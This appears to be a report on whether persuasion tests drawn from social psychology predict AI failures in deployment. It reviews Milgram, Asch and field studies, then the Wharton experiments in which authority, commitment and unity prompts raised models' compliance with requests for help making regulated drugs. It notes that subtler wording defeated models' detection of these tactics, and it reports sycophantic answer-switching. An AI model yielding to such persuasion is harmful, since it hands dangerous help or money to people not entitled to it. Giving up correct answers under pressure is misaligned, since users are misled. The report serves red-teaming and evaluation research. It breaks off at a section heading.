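# Persuasion tests from social psychology as predictors of AI failures in production

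## What it means for a persuasion test to predict a failure

A persuasion test adds a social influence, such as a claim of authority or a compliment, to a request and measures how an AI system's response changes. Researchers took these influences from social psychology, which has long studied why people say yes to requests. They now want to know whether the test results predict how AI systems fail in production, where people or organisations use them for real purposes.

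A laboratory test might have a researcher pose as a stranger and ask a model for something it should refuse. In half of the conversations the stranger also claims to have authority, and the model complies more often in those. In production, a customer who has missed the deadline for returning a coat might falsely tell an online shop's automated refund agent that he is a manager at the company, and the agent might pay him. What would make the first event evidence about the second? Both involve a claim of authority, but the request, the money at stake and the model's instructions all differ.

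The shop is imaginary, but CX Today's *When AI Agents Take Actions* describes agents that can reset credentials, change contact details or authorise refunds as high-value targets for fraud.

### The system and the influences

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines a language model as any model for producing natural language. The models relevant here are machine learning systems that developers first train to predict the next word in a sequence, then train further to follow instructions and decline some requests. A reply that declines a request is a refusal. A company that builds on such a model usually writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The shop's system prompt would contain its refund rules.

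An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act. The refund agent can look up an order and send money. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. So the model may agree to a refund that the payment software then blocks. Compliance means doing what the request asks, and it is a failure only when the system should have refused. The agent fails if it pays the man with the late coat, but it should pay a customer whose kettle arrived broken.

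Many persuasion tests draw their influences from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose own summary, Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, names seven principles:

- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a gift or a favour.
- Scarcity: things seem more desirable when they are hard to get.
- Authority: people follow those who appear credible and expert.
- Consistency: people try to act in line with what they have already said or done, so a small commitment makes a larger one likelier.
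- Liking: people agree more readily with those they like, including those who compliment them.
- Social proof: people look to what others are doing, especially when unsure.
- Unity: people favour those with whom they share an identity, such as a family or a group.

### What a score can mean

Suppose the laboratory reports its result as a score for "susceptibility to authority". Researchers cannot observe this property; they see only the model's replies. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls a postulated attribute of this kind a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

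Their example was a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test can be used to forecast sweating without any account of what it measures. But once somebody says that it measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations matter, such as that it measures academic ambition. That explanation becomes less plausible if the scores also track other signs of tension and show almost no relation to social class or career aims. The refund case has rival explanations too. A message from a supposed manager may be longer than an ordinary one, or it may supply facts that the model treats as true.

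*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes two kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent measures of the same construct. If a test measures deference to authority, models that give in to someone falsely claiming to be a manager in a refund chat should also give in when the claim arrives in a forwarded email. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not merely track something else. If the authority score ranks models in the same order as a score for general generosity with refunds, it may be measuring generosity.

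Campbell and Fiske discuss a study that measured people's attitudes to their fathers, bosses and peers, both by interview and by a checklist of traits. They found no evidence of a general attitude to authority that took in both father and boss. In the interviews, attitudes to father and boss correlated at 0.64, but attitudes to father and peer correlated at 0.65, and peers hold no authority. Attitudes to the boss measured by interview correlated at −0.10 with those measured by checklist. The method of asking had produced much of the agreement among the interview results.

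Tests of AI systems have a similar problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept, including refusal, often ranked the models very differently. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The paper does not treat weak agreement as proof that the tests are bad, because a safety concept may have several distinct parts. It also reports that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. A refund agent that reliably refuses people posing as managers may therefore also refuse honest customers.

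Predictive validity is how well test results predict a failure measured separately in production. A researcher could establish it for refunds by running the authority test on the models behind thirty shops' agents, later counting how often each agent paid someone who falsely claimed to be a manager, and correlating the test results with those counts. The shops wouldn't need to know why the correlation holds. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something useful.

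Noise in the test limits the correlation such a study can find. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) explains that the correlation between a test and an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, meaning its consistency when repeated. A reliability of 0.40 caps the correlation at √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the shops record every payout perfectly.

Production records are also not always a reliable measure of persuasion failures. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that attackers took over at least 20,225 accounts in spring 2026 after asking Meta's support chatbot to send reset codes to their own email addresses. Meta blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check the address against the account. Counting those accounts as persuasion failures, which they resemble, would mean checking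 a forecast against the wrong outcome. Other failures involve no persuasion at all. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer-service chatbots, recounts how a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. A score for susceptibility to authority would not have helped predict that error.

An effect has external validity if it holds for prompts, models, settings and users other than those in the test. For example, the claim to be a manager might no longer work if the customer wrote in Spanish or made the claim after twenty messages of argument, or if the shop had switched to another model.

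Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the meaning someone gives a score and the action they base on it, rather than to the test itself. His reason was that scores depend on who is responding and in what context, as well as on the test items. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, agreed and added that more ambitious claims need more support. An authority test might therefore help a developer compare two versions of one model but be nearly useless to a shop deciding how much money to set aside for fraud.

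In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. The dispute changes little for the shop, because Kane also holds that supporting an interpretation does not by itself support a use. On either view, the shop must argue separately that the test suits its purpose. Test makers often haven't fully supported even what their scores mean. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found widespread gaps in the case for their construct validity.

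### Existence, ranking and rate

People use persuasion tests to support claims of quite different strength: that a failure can occur (an existence claim), that one model fails more than another (a ranking claim), or that the failure will occur at a stated frequency (a rate claim).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: complied without the authority claim | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Laboratory: complied with the authority claim | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
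| Shop: paid after a false claim to be a manager | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

Model A's lift, the compliance rate with the persuasion minus the rate without it, is 40 percentage points. This supports the claim that a model like this can comply with someone who falsely claims to be a manager, and the shop's records confirm it.

The laboratory test fails to predict how the models rank in the shop. Model A does worse in the laboratory but better in the shop, perhaps because it follows the written refund policy in the shop's system prompt more closely. The laboratory prompt had no such policy.

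The rate is a poor prediction, since 60% is far from 2%. Even if the rates matched, they wouldn't be enough to predict the shop's losses, which also depend on how often customers lie, and no laboratory result includes that number. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a false claim to be a manager, a 60% success rate means 30 wrongful payouts in every 50,000 conversations, while the 2% in the table means one.

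A clean result also doesn't rule out the failure. If a model refuses all 100 test requests, its true failure rate under the same conditions could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% confidence bound, and a busy shop would notice that rate.

Experiments have shown that persuasion can make language models more likely to comply with objectionable requests. In *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), persuasion raised one model's compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), it raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% across three later models. These figures don't estimate how often a refund agent will pay the wrong person.

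### The argument from test to forecast

Kane's advice is to write out every inference between the response on a test and the claim someone wants to make from it. For the refund agent the argument runs like this:

1. The prompt applies the influence it names. The added text works as a claim of authority, and nothing that came along with it, such as extra length, explains the change in the model's replies. Evidence for this is evidence of manipulation validity.
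2. The scored response is the failure. The laboratory may count a reply that agrees to help, while the shop loses money only when a payment reaches someone with no right to it. How well the two match is outcome validity.
3. The effect survives changes of wording and model. Customers will not use the researcher's sentence, and the shop will replace its model sooner or later.
4. Production contains the same conditions. Customers do make false claims of authority, the agent has comparable instructions and freedom to act, and the model does not behave differently in the laboratory because it recognises a test (researchers call that recognition evaluation awareness).
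5. The test adds to what simpler predictors give. The shop already knows its refund limit and could easily find out how often the agent overpays when nobody applies any pressure. It may know the model's size too, which Kearns found so strong a predictor of benchmark results that some estimates of separate abilities became stand-ins for it.

If all five hold, the laboratory result should improve a forecast of wrongful payouts. Some claims need only part of the argument. Showing that the agent can fail requires only that the test scores the real failure and that the conditions for it occur in the shop at least occasionally. Choosing between two models requires them to rank in the same order in the shop as in the laboratory, though the size of the gap can differ. Setting a budget requires the size to match as well, along with a count of how many customers try to persuade the agent.

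Unlike the other requirements, the requirement that the prompt apply the influence it names can be broken by a test that still predicts well. Suppose a prompt that claims authority moves the model only because the message is long. If customers who pose as managers also write long messages, the laboratory score may still forecast the payouts. But if the shop trusts the label and tells the agent to ignore all claims of rank, the agent will go on paying people who write long messages. The label also matters wherever nobody has yet collected production data. Cronbach and Meehl observed that people who use tests to make predictions about new situations have to rely on constructs of some generality, and a shop about to switch on its first refund agent is in that position.

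## How well laboratory studies of social influence predict what people do elsewhere

Psychologists have argued for sixty years over whether their experiments on obedience and persuasion describe how people behave outside the laboratory. Researchers have some direct evidence from testing the same influences on nurses at work, hotel guests and homeowners.

### Obedience in the laboratory

Stanley Milgram, then at Yale University, ran the best-known experiment on authority. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men for what they believed was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an accomplice, posing as another volunteer, the "learner". The learner was strapped to a chair in the next room. Each time he answered wrongly, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches on a shock generator, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. At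 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If the teacher balked, an experimenter in a grey coat used up to four scripted prods, from "Please continue" to telling him that he had no other choice.

In Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) gave what they believed were electric shocks up to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the experiment predicted, on average, that 1.2% would go to 450.

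This is good evidence that ordinary people can obey such orders. It is a poor estimate of how often they do, because Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment and the rate moved enormously between them. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, assembled the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Across all of them 323 of 740 people obeyed, or 43.6%. Some of the versions:

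| What happened in this version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 |
| The learner cried out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and could be reached only by telephone | 9 of 40 |
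| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 |

Two further versions followed the same script with different actors. In one, 26 of 40 people (65%) obeyed, and in the other, 20 of 40 (50%) did. Chance could easily produce that gap, because with only 40 people, an observed rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 78%.

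Milgram's experiments are also a less clear measure of deference to authority than textbooks suggest. When nobody directly told participants to raise the shocks, 12% went to the end, compared with 49% in the other versions. Yet when the experimenter was called away and put an apparent fellow volunteer in charge of the shock levels, 11 of 20 people still obeyed. Haslam and colleagues conclude that earlier accounts may have overestimated the importance of the authority's legitimacy. They add that tape recordings show the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prods, and that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, although Milgram had reported that nearly all of them believed in it. If the doubters kept pressing switches because they thought nobody was being hurt, the 65% obedience rate overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone.

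Milgram's procedure still produces high obedience. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated one version in 2006 but, to protect participants, stopped everyone at 150 volts, where the learner first protests aloud. In the main condition, 28 of 40 people were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's version. Of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts, 79% continued to the end, at 450 volts. If that rate still held, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts, but this is an extrapolation. Elms (2009), who had been Milgram's research assistant, asked how far Burger's study counted as a replication. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, found that 36 of 40 participants in the standard role went to 150 volts, the highest level in their experiment.

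### The same order in two hospitals

All of that evidence comes from people who knew they were in an experiment. Two studies tested nurses' obedience during ordinary work and got opposite results. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes both.

Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man calling himself Dr Smith telephone 22 nurses on night duty and tell each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. None of the nurses had met him, hospital rules forbade telephone orders for medication, and the drug, a sugar pill the researchers had invented, was not on the ward's stock list. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give it, and a hidden observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would refuse.

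Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses in 1977, also with an order for an overdose. Only two prepared to give it.

They had changed three things. The caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which the nurses also knew, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching material, attributes the different result to the chance to discuss the order. That is plausible, since two defiant peers reduced obedience in Milgram's laboratory. The familiar drug is at least as plausible an explanation, because about half of Hofling's compliant nurses said afterwards that they had not noticed the dose was too high, and a nurse who handles Valium every week would be more likely to notice. The known name is the least likely explanation, since a familiar doctor should make an order more credible. The study cannot separate the effects of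 the three changes, because every nurse experienced all of them.

Those interviews also raise a doubt about what Hofling measured. The study counted nurses who misread the label together with nurses who deferred to the doctor, because both set out to give the patient the wrong dose. It also had no comparison call from somebody without a doctor's title, so it gives a compliance rate but no lift. It therefore cannot show how much of the 95% came from authority and how much from working on a ward where, the nurses said, doctors gave orders by telephone all the time.

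Milgram's 65% obedience rate would have been 30 percentage points too low as a prediction for Hofling's nurses and 54 points too high for Rank and Jacobson's. Simply Psychology also reports a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues in which a senior doctor gave 48 children's resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 followed it.

### Going along with the group

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Solomon Asch asked 123 male students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Each student answered in a group whose other members were all Asch's accomplices, and in 12 of the 18 rounds the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them in 36.8% of those rounds. People judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

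The average hides large differences between people. About a quarter of the students never gave in, while some followed the majority nearly every time.

*Culture and Conformity*, a meta-analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith (1996), pooled results from 133 experiments in 17 countries that used a version of Asch's task. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and conformity tended to be higher in countries with more collectivist cultures. So even when experiments used nearly the same task, the conformity rate in one decade or country did not reliably predict the rate in another.

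*Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* describes two experiments with trainees in simulated clinical tasks, which are closer to real work than Asch's line comparisons. In one, most of the medical trainees put a needle into the wrong part of a model knee after seeing needle holes there. In the other, most medical and nursing students reported incorrect vital signs after hearing accomplices report the same values. Conformity clearly isn't confined to trivial judgements, but it may have a different cause here. A trainee who is unsure where a needle goes has good reason to treat other people's choices as information, whereas Asch's students could see that the majority was wrong.

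### Towels and road signs

Researchers have tested some of Cialdini's principles on people who did not know they were in a study. In *A Room with a Viewpoint* (2008), Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius tested social proof by placing cards in hotel bathrooms that asked guests to reuse their towels. When the card appealed to the environment, 35.1% of guests did so, compared with 44.1% when it said that most other guests reused theirs.

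Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter tested similar cards in two German hotels (*A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, 2014). Both kinds of card worked better than no card, but telling guests what others did worked no better than the environmental appeal. Towel reuse was already high in these hotels, which may have left little room for social proof to increase it. The advantage found in the original study may also depend on the country, or it may have been partly luck. Both studies took place in the field, so running a study outside the laboratory does not guarantee that its result will hold elsewhere.

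The foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request is meant to make people more likely to agree to a large one, has a similar history. In *Compliance without Pressure*, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their lawns. About 17% agreed when asked outright, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign on the same subject. Later experiments rarely found an effect nearly that large. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, a meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983), found a weak effect on average, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or one in the wrong direction.

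### Laboratory and field effects in bulk

Examples like these can be picked to suit an argument, so a comparison across the whole discipline is more useful. In 1999 Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman collected 38 pairs of results, each comparing the average effect of something in the laboratory with its average effect in the field. Laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.73, and the researchers concluded that psychological laboratories had been finding truths rather than trivialities. But ingratiation, which includes flattery, improved people's evaluations of the ingratiator by 0.38 standard deviations in university studies and lowered them by 0.07 in field studies.

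Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost the same, at 0.71, but it varied greatly by branch of psychology:

| | Industrial–organisational psychology | Social psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between laboratory and field effects | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Effects that changed sign in the field | 2 of 71 (2.8%) | 21 of 80 (26.3%) |

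Industrial–organisational psychology studies people at work, in areas such as hiring and training. The persuasion experiments belong to social psychology, where roughly one effect in four reversed direction outside the laboratory. The correlation of 0.53 excludes one extreme pair, from research on imaginary and real groups, and drops to 0.29 when that pair is included. Meta-analyses also tend to cover topics on which many researchers have already had some success, so a new laboratory finding may well hold up less well elsewhere than these did.

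Laboratory studies of social influence can mispredict behavior elsewhere partly because social psychologists often study small effects. Across all branches of psychology, 22.7% of small laboratory effects reversed direction in the field, compared with 2.6% of large ones. Laboratory results for a technique with a weak average effect, such as the foot in the door, are therefore less reliable predictors than the overall correlation between laboratory and field results suggests. That correspondence also varied widely between topics within a branch, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* quotes Mitchell's advice to judge external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

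### Why a high correlation is not a forecast

A correlation measures how closely laboratory and field effects rise and fall together, so it can be high even when their sizes differ. If every influence had exactly half the effect in the field that it had in the laboratory, the correlation would be 1, but a forecast that used the laboratory figures unchanged would overestimate every effect by a factor of two.

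In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects were similar in size on average but often differed widely in individual cases. The average effect was 0.17 in both settings, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and the difference between a laboratory effect and its field counterpart had a standard deviation of 0.18. For a laboratory effect of typical size, it would therefore not be unusual to find a field effect of zero or one twice as large.

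Effect sizes also describe only the difference between two groups, so they don't show the rate in either group. A nine-point increase could take towel reuse from 35% to 44% or from 80% to 89%. A hotel manager deciding how many towels to wash needs the actual rate, and would have to count towels in that hotel to find it.

The correlation is also calculated across topics, so it can show that influences with strong effects in the laboratory tend to have strong effects in the field, but not which people are most easily influenced. Each effect is an average over many people, and very different groups can produce the same average. If a group yields 37% of the time, every member may yield on about a third of occasions, or a third of them may yield almost always and the rest hardly ever. Some of Asch's students never yielded and some nearly always did, so the group's 36.8% would have been a bad forecast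 for either. A company that relies on one language model is like someone trying to forecast a single student, and has to measure that model's failures directly.

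## The experiments that apply persuasion principles to language models

A language model starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can put the same question to it thousands of times. Asch could not have done this with one of his students. The largest persuasion tests of this kind come from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, and Cialdini was one of the researchers.

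### The 2025 study

In 2025 Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user and to explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it was supposed to refuse. For each of Cialdini's seven principles, they wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. The authority prompt, for example, cited a famous AI developer's endorsement of the request, while its control cited an endorsement from somebody who knew nothing about AI.

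Two requests, seven principles and two versions of the prompt, control and persuasive, make 28 combinations. The researchers ran each one 1,000 times because the model picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt can differ. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones. It rose significantly in 13 of the 14 pairings of principle and request. The exception was liking with the drug request, where the model already complied 99.9% of the time without a compliment.

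Commitment, the foot-in-the-door technique, raised compliance to 100% for both requests. This would be surprising if the model were copying people, because the technique has only a weak average effect on humans. Another possible explanation is that the model was continuing the pattern set by its first answer.

The average increase in compliance fell from 38.7 to 28.4 percentage points when the researchers tested requests involving three more insults and two more drugs. In a pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model, persuasion raised compliance only about half the time. In the other cases, GPT-4o already refused or complied nearly every time. The researchers called their result an existence proof, which is fair, and Wharton now labels the study preliminary.

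### The 2026 study

The successor, published in PNAS in May 2026, used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three can reason in writing before they answer, and the researchers turned this feature on. Newer generations have since overtaken all three models.

Meincke and colleagues dropped the insults and asked only for help making regulated substances, one from each of six categories: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor chemical. They again wrote one pair of prompts for each principle. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt versions, for a total of 126,000. Compliance rose from 35.3% without the persuasion principles to 51.3% with them.

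| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Commitment accounts for about a third of the total. Without it, the mean lift drops from 16 points to about 12.

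Each figure in the table is an average over 18 pairings of a model with a substance, and results could differ greatly between pairings. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, highlights Claude Haiku 4.5 and the steroid. The model complied 6% of the time when the person asking was a stranger and 66% when she was a relative. This 60-point increase is nearly three times the average for unity, so a reader who saw only this example would badly overestimate the principle's effect.

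Another language model scored the replies on a three-level scale, chosen because newer models often hedge instead of simply refusing or complying. A reply counted as partial compliance if it gave some of the chemistry but withheld key details such as quantities, and as full compliance if it included them. The 35.3% and 51.3% figures count both partial and full compliance, so they are not rates of usable instructions.

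Two people checked the automated scorer on a random sample of conversations, and their ratings correlated with its ratings at about 0.73. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) gives the sample size as 70, which is small enough that the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Consistent leniency in the scorer also wouldn't be evident from the correlation, because a lenient scorer would still rank the replies in much the same order as the human raters. Leniency would raise both the control rate and the persuasion rate but leave much of the gap between them, so the check supports the gap more than it supports either rate.

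Meincke and colleagues offer two reasons why the lift was so much smaller than in 2025. The earlier study used an older, smaller model that did no reasoning, and it included an easier request, for an insult. The insults can't explain much of the difference, because the 2025 lift was almost the same for insults (39 points) as for the drug (38 points). The models are a better explanation, but the substances and most of the prompts also changed, so the two studies don't measure how much more resistant models became in a year.

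### Requests that models sometimes refuse

Persuasion cannot raise compliance with a request that a model always grants, and its effect is hard to see on one that the model almost always refuses. Both problems arose in the GPT-4o pilot, so the researchers screened the substances for the 2026 study. They took candidates from the US federal drug schedules and an official list of regulated chemicals, sorted them by pharmacological category and tested each one on the models without persuasion. They then drew one substance per category from those for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

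This is better than picking substances by hand, because the researchers could not simply choose the ones that made persuasion look strong. It also makes any effect much easier to detect, but the size of that effect is a poor guide to how well persuasion would work on requests outside the band.

A little arithmetic shows why. The odds of compliance are the chance that the model complies divided by the chance that it doesn't. Going from 35.3% to 51.3% multiplies the odds by about 1.93. (Knowledge at Wharton says that persuasion more than doubled them, a slight exaggeration.) If persuasion multiplied the odds by the same amount for every request, the lift would depend heavily on the starting point:

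| Compliance without persuasion | Compliance with persuasion | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 17.7% | 7.7 |
| 35.3% | 51.3% | 16.0 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

In the middle band, 500 conversations with each prompt would produce about 177 compliant replies without persuasion and 257 with it, a clear difference. If the model complied only 1% of the time without persuasion, the same number of conversations would produce about five compliant replies, compared with about ten with persuasion, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

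Real effects don't have to follow this rule. In the 2025 study, the authority prompt raised compliance with the drug request from 4.7% to 95.2%, which multiplies the odds by about 400. So a low starting rate does not guarantee a small lift. Somebody has to measure the lift at that rate, because we can't assume it will be the same 16 points.

The researchers chose substances for which compliance would be neither very rare nor nearly certain, so the 35.3% is not an estimate of how often these models help people make drugs. For the same reason, refusals may have improved between the two studies even though the control rates were similar (33.3% and 35.3%).

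The refund agent from the start of this report would face requests of both sorts. A request to return a coat two days late may be in the middle band, where a claim to be a manager could change the decision. A request for a refund on a coat the customer never bought is probably well outside it. To use the Wharton lift, a shop would first have to know how many of its requests fall into each group, and it could then test its own agent on those requests instead.

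### One pair of prompts for each principle

The control prompts show how much wording matters. None of the seven was supposed to contain the principle under test, and all asked the same models about the same six substances. Yet compliance ranged from 19% with the control for liking to 57% with the control for social proof. That 38-point spread is more than twice the average lift. Chance can't explain it, because each control rate is based on 9,000 conversations and has a margin of error of about one point.

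In 2025 the spread had been even wider. GPT-4o mini's compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across seven control versions of the same drug request, which differed in ways the researchers regarded as neutral.

The control prompt for commitment contains only the question, which makes it a useful baseline for the other prompts. In 2026, it got 47% compliance. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking and reciprocity got between 26% and 35%, and the one for unity got 45%. Claiming authority raised compliance compared with the same scene without it, but a user would have done better by simply asking. Perhaps the invented scene made the models more cautious, and the claim of authority only partly offset that.

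The matched control is the right comparison for a psychologist because it isolates the effect of authority. A company worried about misuse needs to know whether people get more out of its system by claiming authority than by asking plainly. On these figures, claiming authority with that particular prompt gave them no advantage over a plain request.

The differences between control prompts don't by themselves make the lifts wrong, because each persuasive prompt has its own control and any wording the two share affects both. But each principle has only one pair of prompts. Running the authority pair 500 times with each model and substance measures that pair's effect very precisely, without showing the effect of the many other ways a person could claim authority.

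Hofling's hospital experiment had the same weakness. Calling another thousand nurses and reading them the same script would not have predicted how few would obey Rank and Jacobson's version of the order.

The uncertainty about a principle's average lift can be split into two parts:

uncertainty² = τ² / k + s² / n

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true lift across wordings of the principle, and k is the number of wordings tested. The second term is the sampling error, which shrinks as the number of conversations, n, grows. For authority in the 2026 study, the sampling error is about 0.7 points. Suppose τ is 8 points. With one wording, the total uncertainty is also about 8 points, nearly as large as the measured lift of 10, and a million extra conversations would barely reduce it. Using sixteen wordings with the same total number of conversations would reduce it to about 2.

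The 8 points are invented. A study with one pair per principle can't measure the real figure, but there are signs that it is large. Meincke and colleagues report that effects varied substantially with the wording of each principle, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking of the principles. The ranking did change between their two studies. Authority was the second most effective principle for the drug request in 2025, with a lift of 90 points, but came fourth in 2026, with a lift of 10.

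Wording can even reverse the effect. Two of the researchers, Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, told Dolan that newer models comply much less when they detect a persuasion tactic. During testing, some models' written reasoning included remarks that the user was flattering them. The researchers then made their prompts subtler, for instance by placing a sign of time pressure among a lot of dull technical information. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can be persuaded at all, but it means that the 16-point figure comes from prompts developed by people who had seen cruder ones fail. Ordinary users may be much less skilled at writing such prompts.

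Meincke and Shapiro mention another seemingly trivial difference in wording. Telling a model that a survey of people favoured compliance made it more likely to comply, but citing a survey of AIs had no effect.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, has found a similar reversal. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how readily models abandon an answer under pressure. When the user stated an opinion, one model gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When the user only expressed doubt, the same model gave up wrong answers more readily, by 17.5 points. Whether pressure seems to make the model more or less accurate therefore depends on which kind of pressure a researcher tests.

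The remedy is to write several versions. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, which tests whether models follow dangerous orders in a hospital, words each of its six kinds of social pressure in three ways. Three versions are a small sample, but they let a reader see whether a result depends on a single sentence.

The best argument for the Wharton result is its consistency. Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of three models and seven principles, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. All three models received the same seven pairs of prompts, so the 21 results aren't independent. Counting only the pairs, the chance that all seven would be positive if persuasion did nothing is one in 128, compared with about one in two million for 21 independent results. That is good evidence that persuasion of this kind tends to raise compliance with borderline requests,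 and the agreement between three companies' models makes it unlikely that the cause is a quirk of one company's training. It is much weaker evidence of how large the increase would be with somebody else's prompts.

### Rank in a simulated workplace

In the Wharton experiments, the person with authority was usually an outsider. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested authority inside an organisation. They had language models act out conversations between characters of different rank, in 14 pairs of roles such as a school principal and a teacher, or a head chef and a sous chef. Human judges agreed that 96.5% of the character pairs differed in status. One character then made an unsafe request, taken from a standard set of requests that models should refuse.

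All six models in the main comparison complied more often when the senior character asked. Compliance rates ranged from 5.2% to 8.1% for requests from juniors and from 7.4% to 11.5% for requests from seniors. Each model's rate was between 2.0 and 3.7 percentage points higher for seniors.

That 3-point effect is smaller than the 10 points for authority at Wharton, but the starting rates were also far lower because nobody had selected the requests from a middle band. The effects are close when measured as odds. Seniority multiplied the odds of compliance by between 1.3 and 1.7, depending on the model, and the Wharton authority prompt by about 1.6. The designs are so different that the match may be a coincidence, but much of the gap between 10 points and 3 may reflect which requests the researchers chose rather than how strongly the models respond to authority.

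The senior character's authority may not explain the difference, because the experiment changes the role the model plays as well as the rank of the character asking. When the principal asks, the model plays a teacher, and when the teacher asks, it plays a principal. Models that play principals might be more careful, whoever is asking. A third condition, with two characters of equal rank, would have helped to separate these explanations.

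The numbers are also less reliable than those from Wharton. Human annotators agreed with the automated scorer in only about 80% of the conversations they checked. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the paper gives a difference of 3.4 points in its main results and 1.8 in a comparison of model sizes. In that comparison, the effect was generally smaller in larger models, and one of them, Mistral 24B, complied slightly less with seniors than with juniors (2.2% versus 2.4%).

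Vijjini and colleagues then described the effect to the models and instructed them not to show it. GPT-5's compliance fell to 0.2% of requests from juniors and 0.3% of those from seniors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, still complied with 5.3% and 6.8% respectively. Without the instruction, the two models had been less than two percentage points apart. A company that always gives its agent such an instruction would learn little about the agent from a test without one.

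### The same falsehood fifty times

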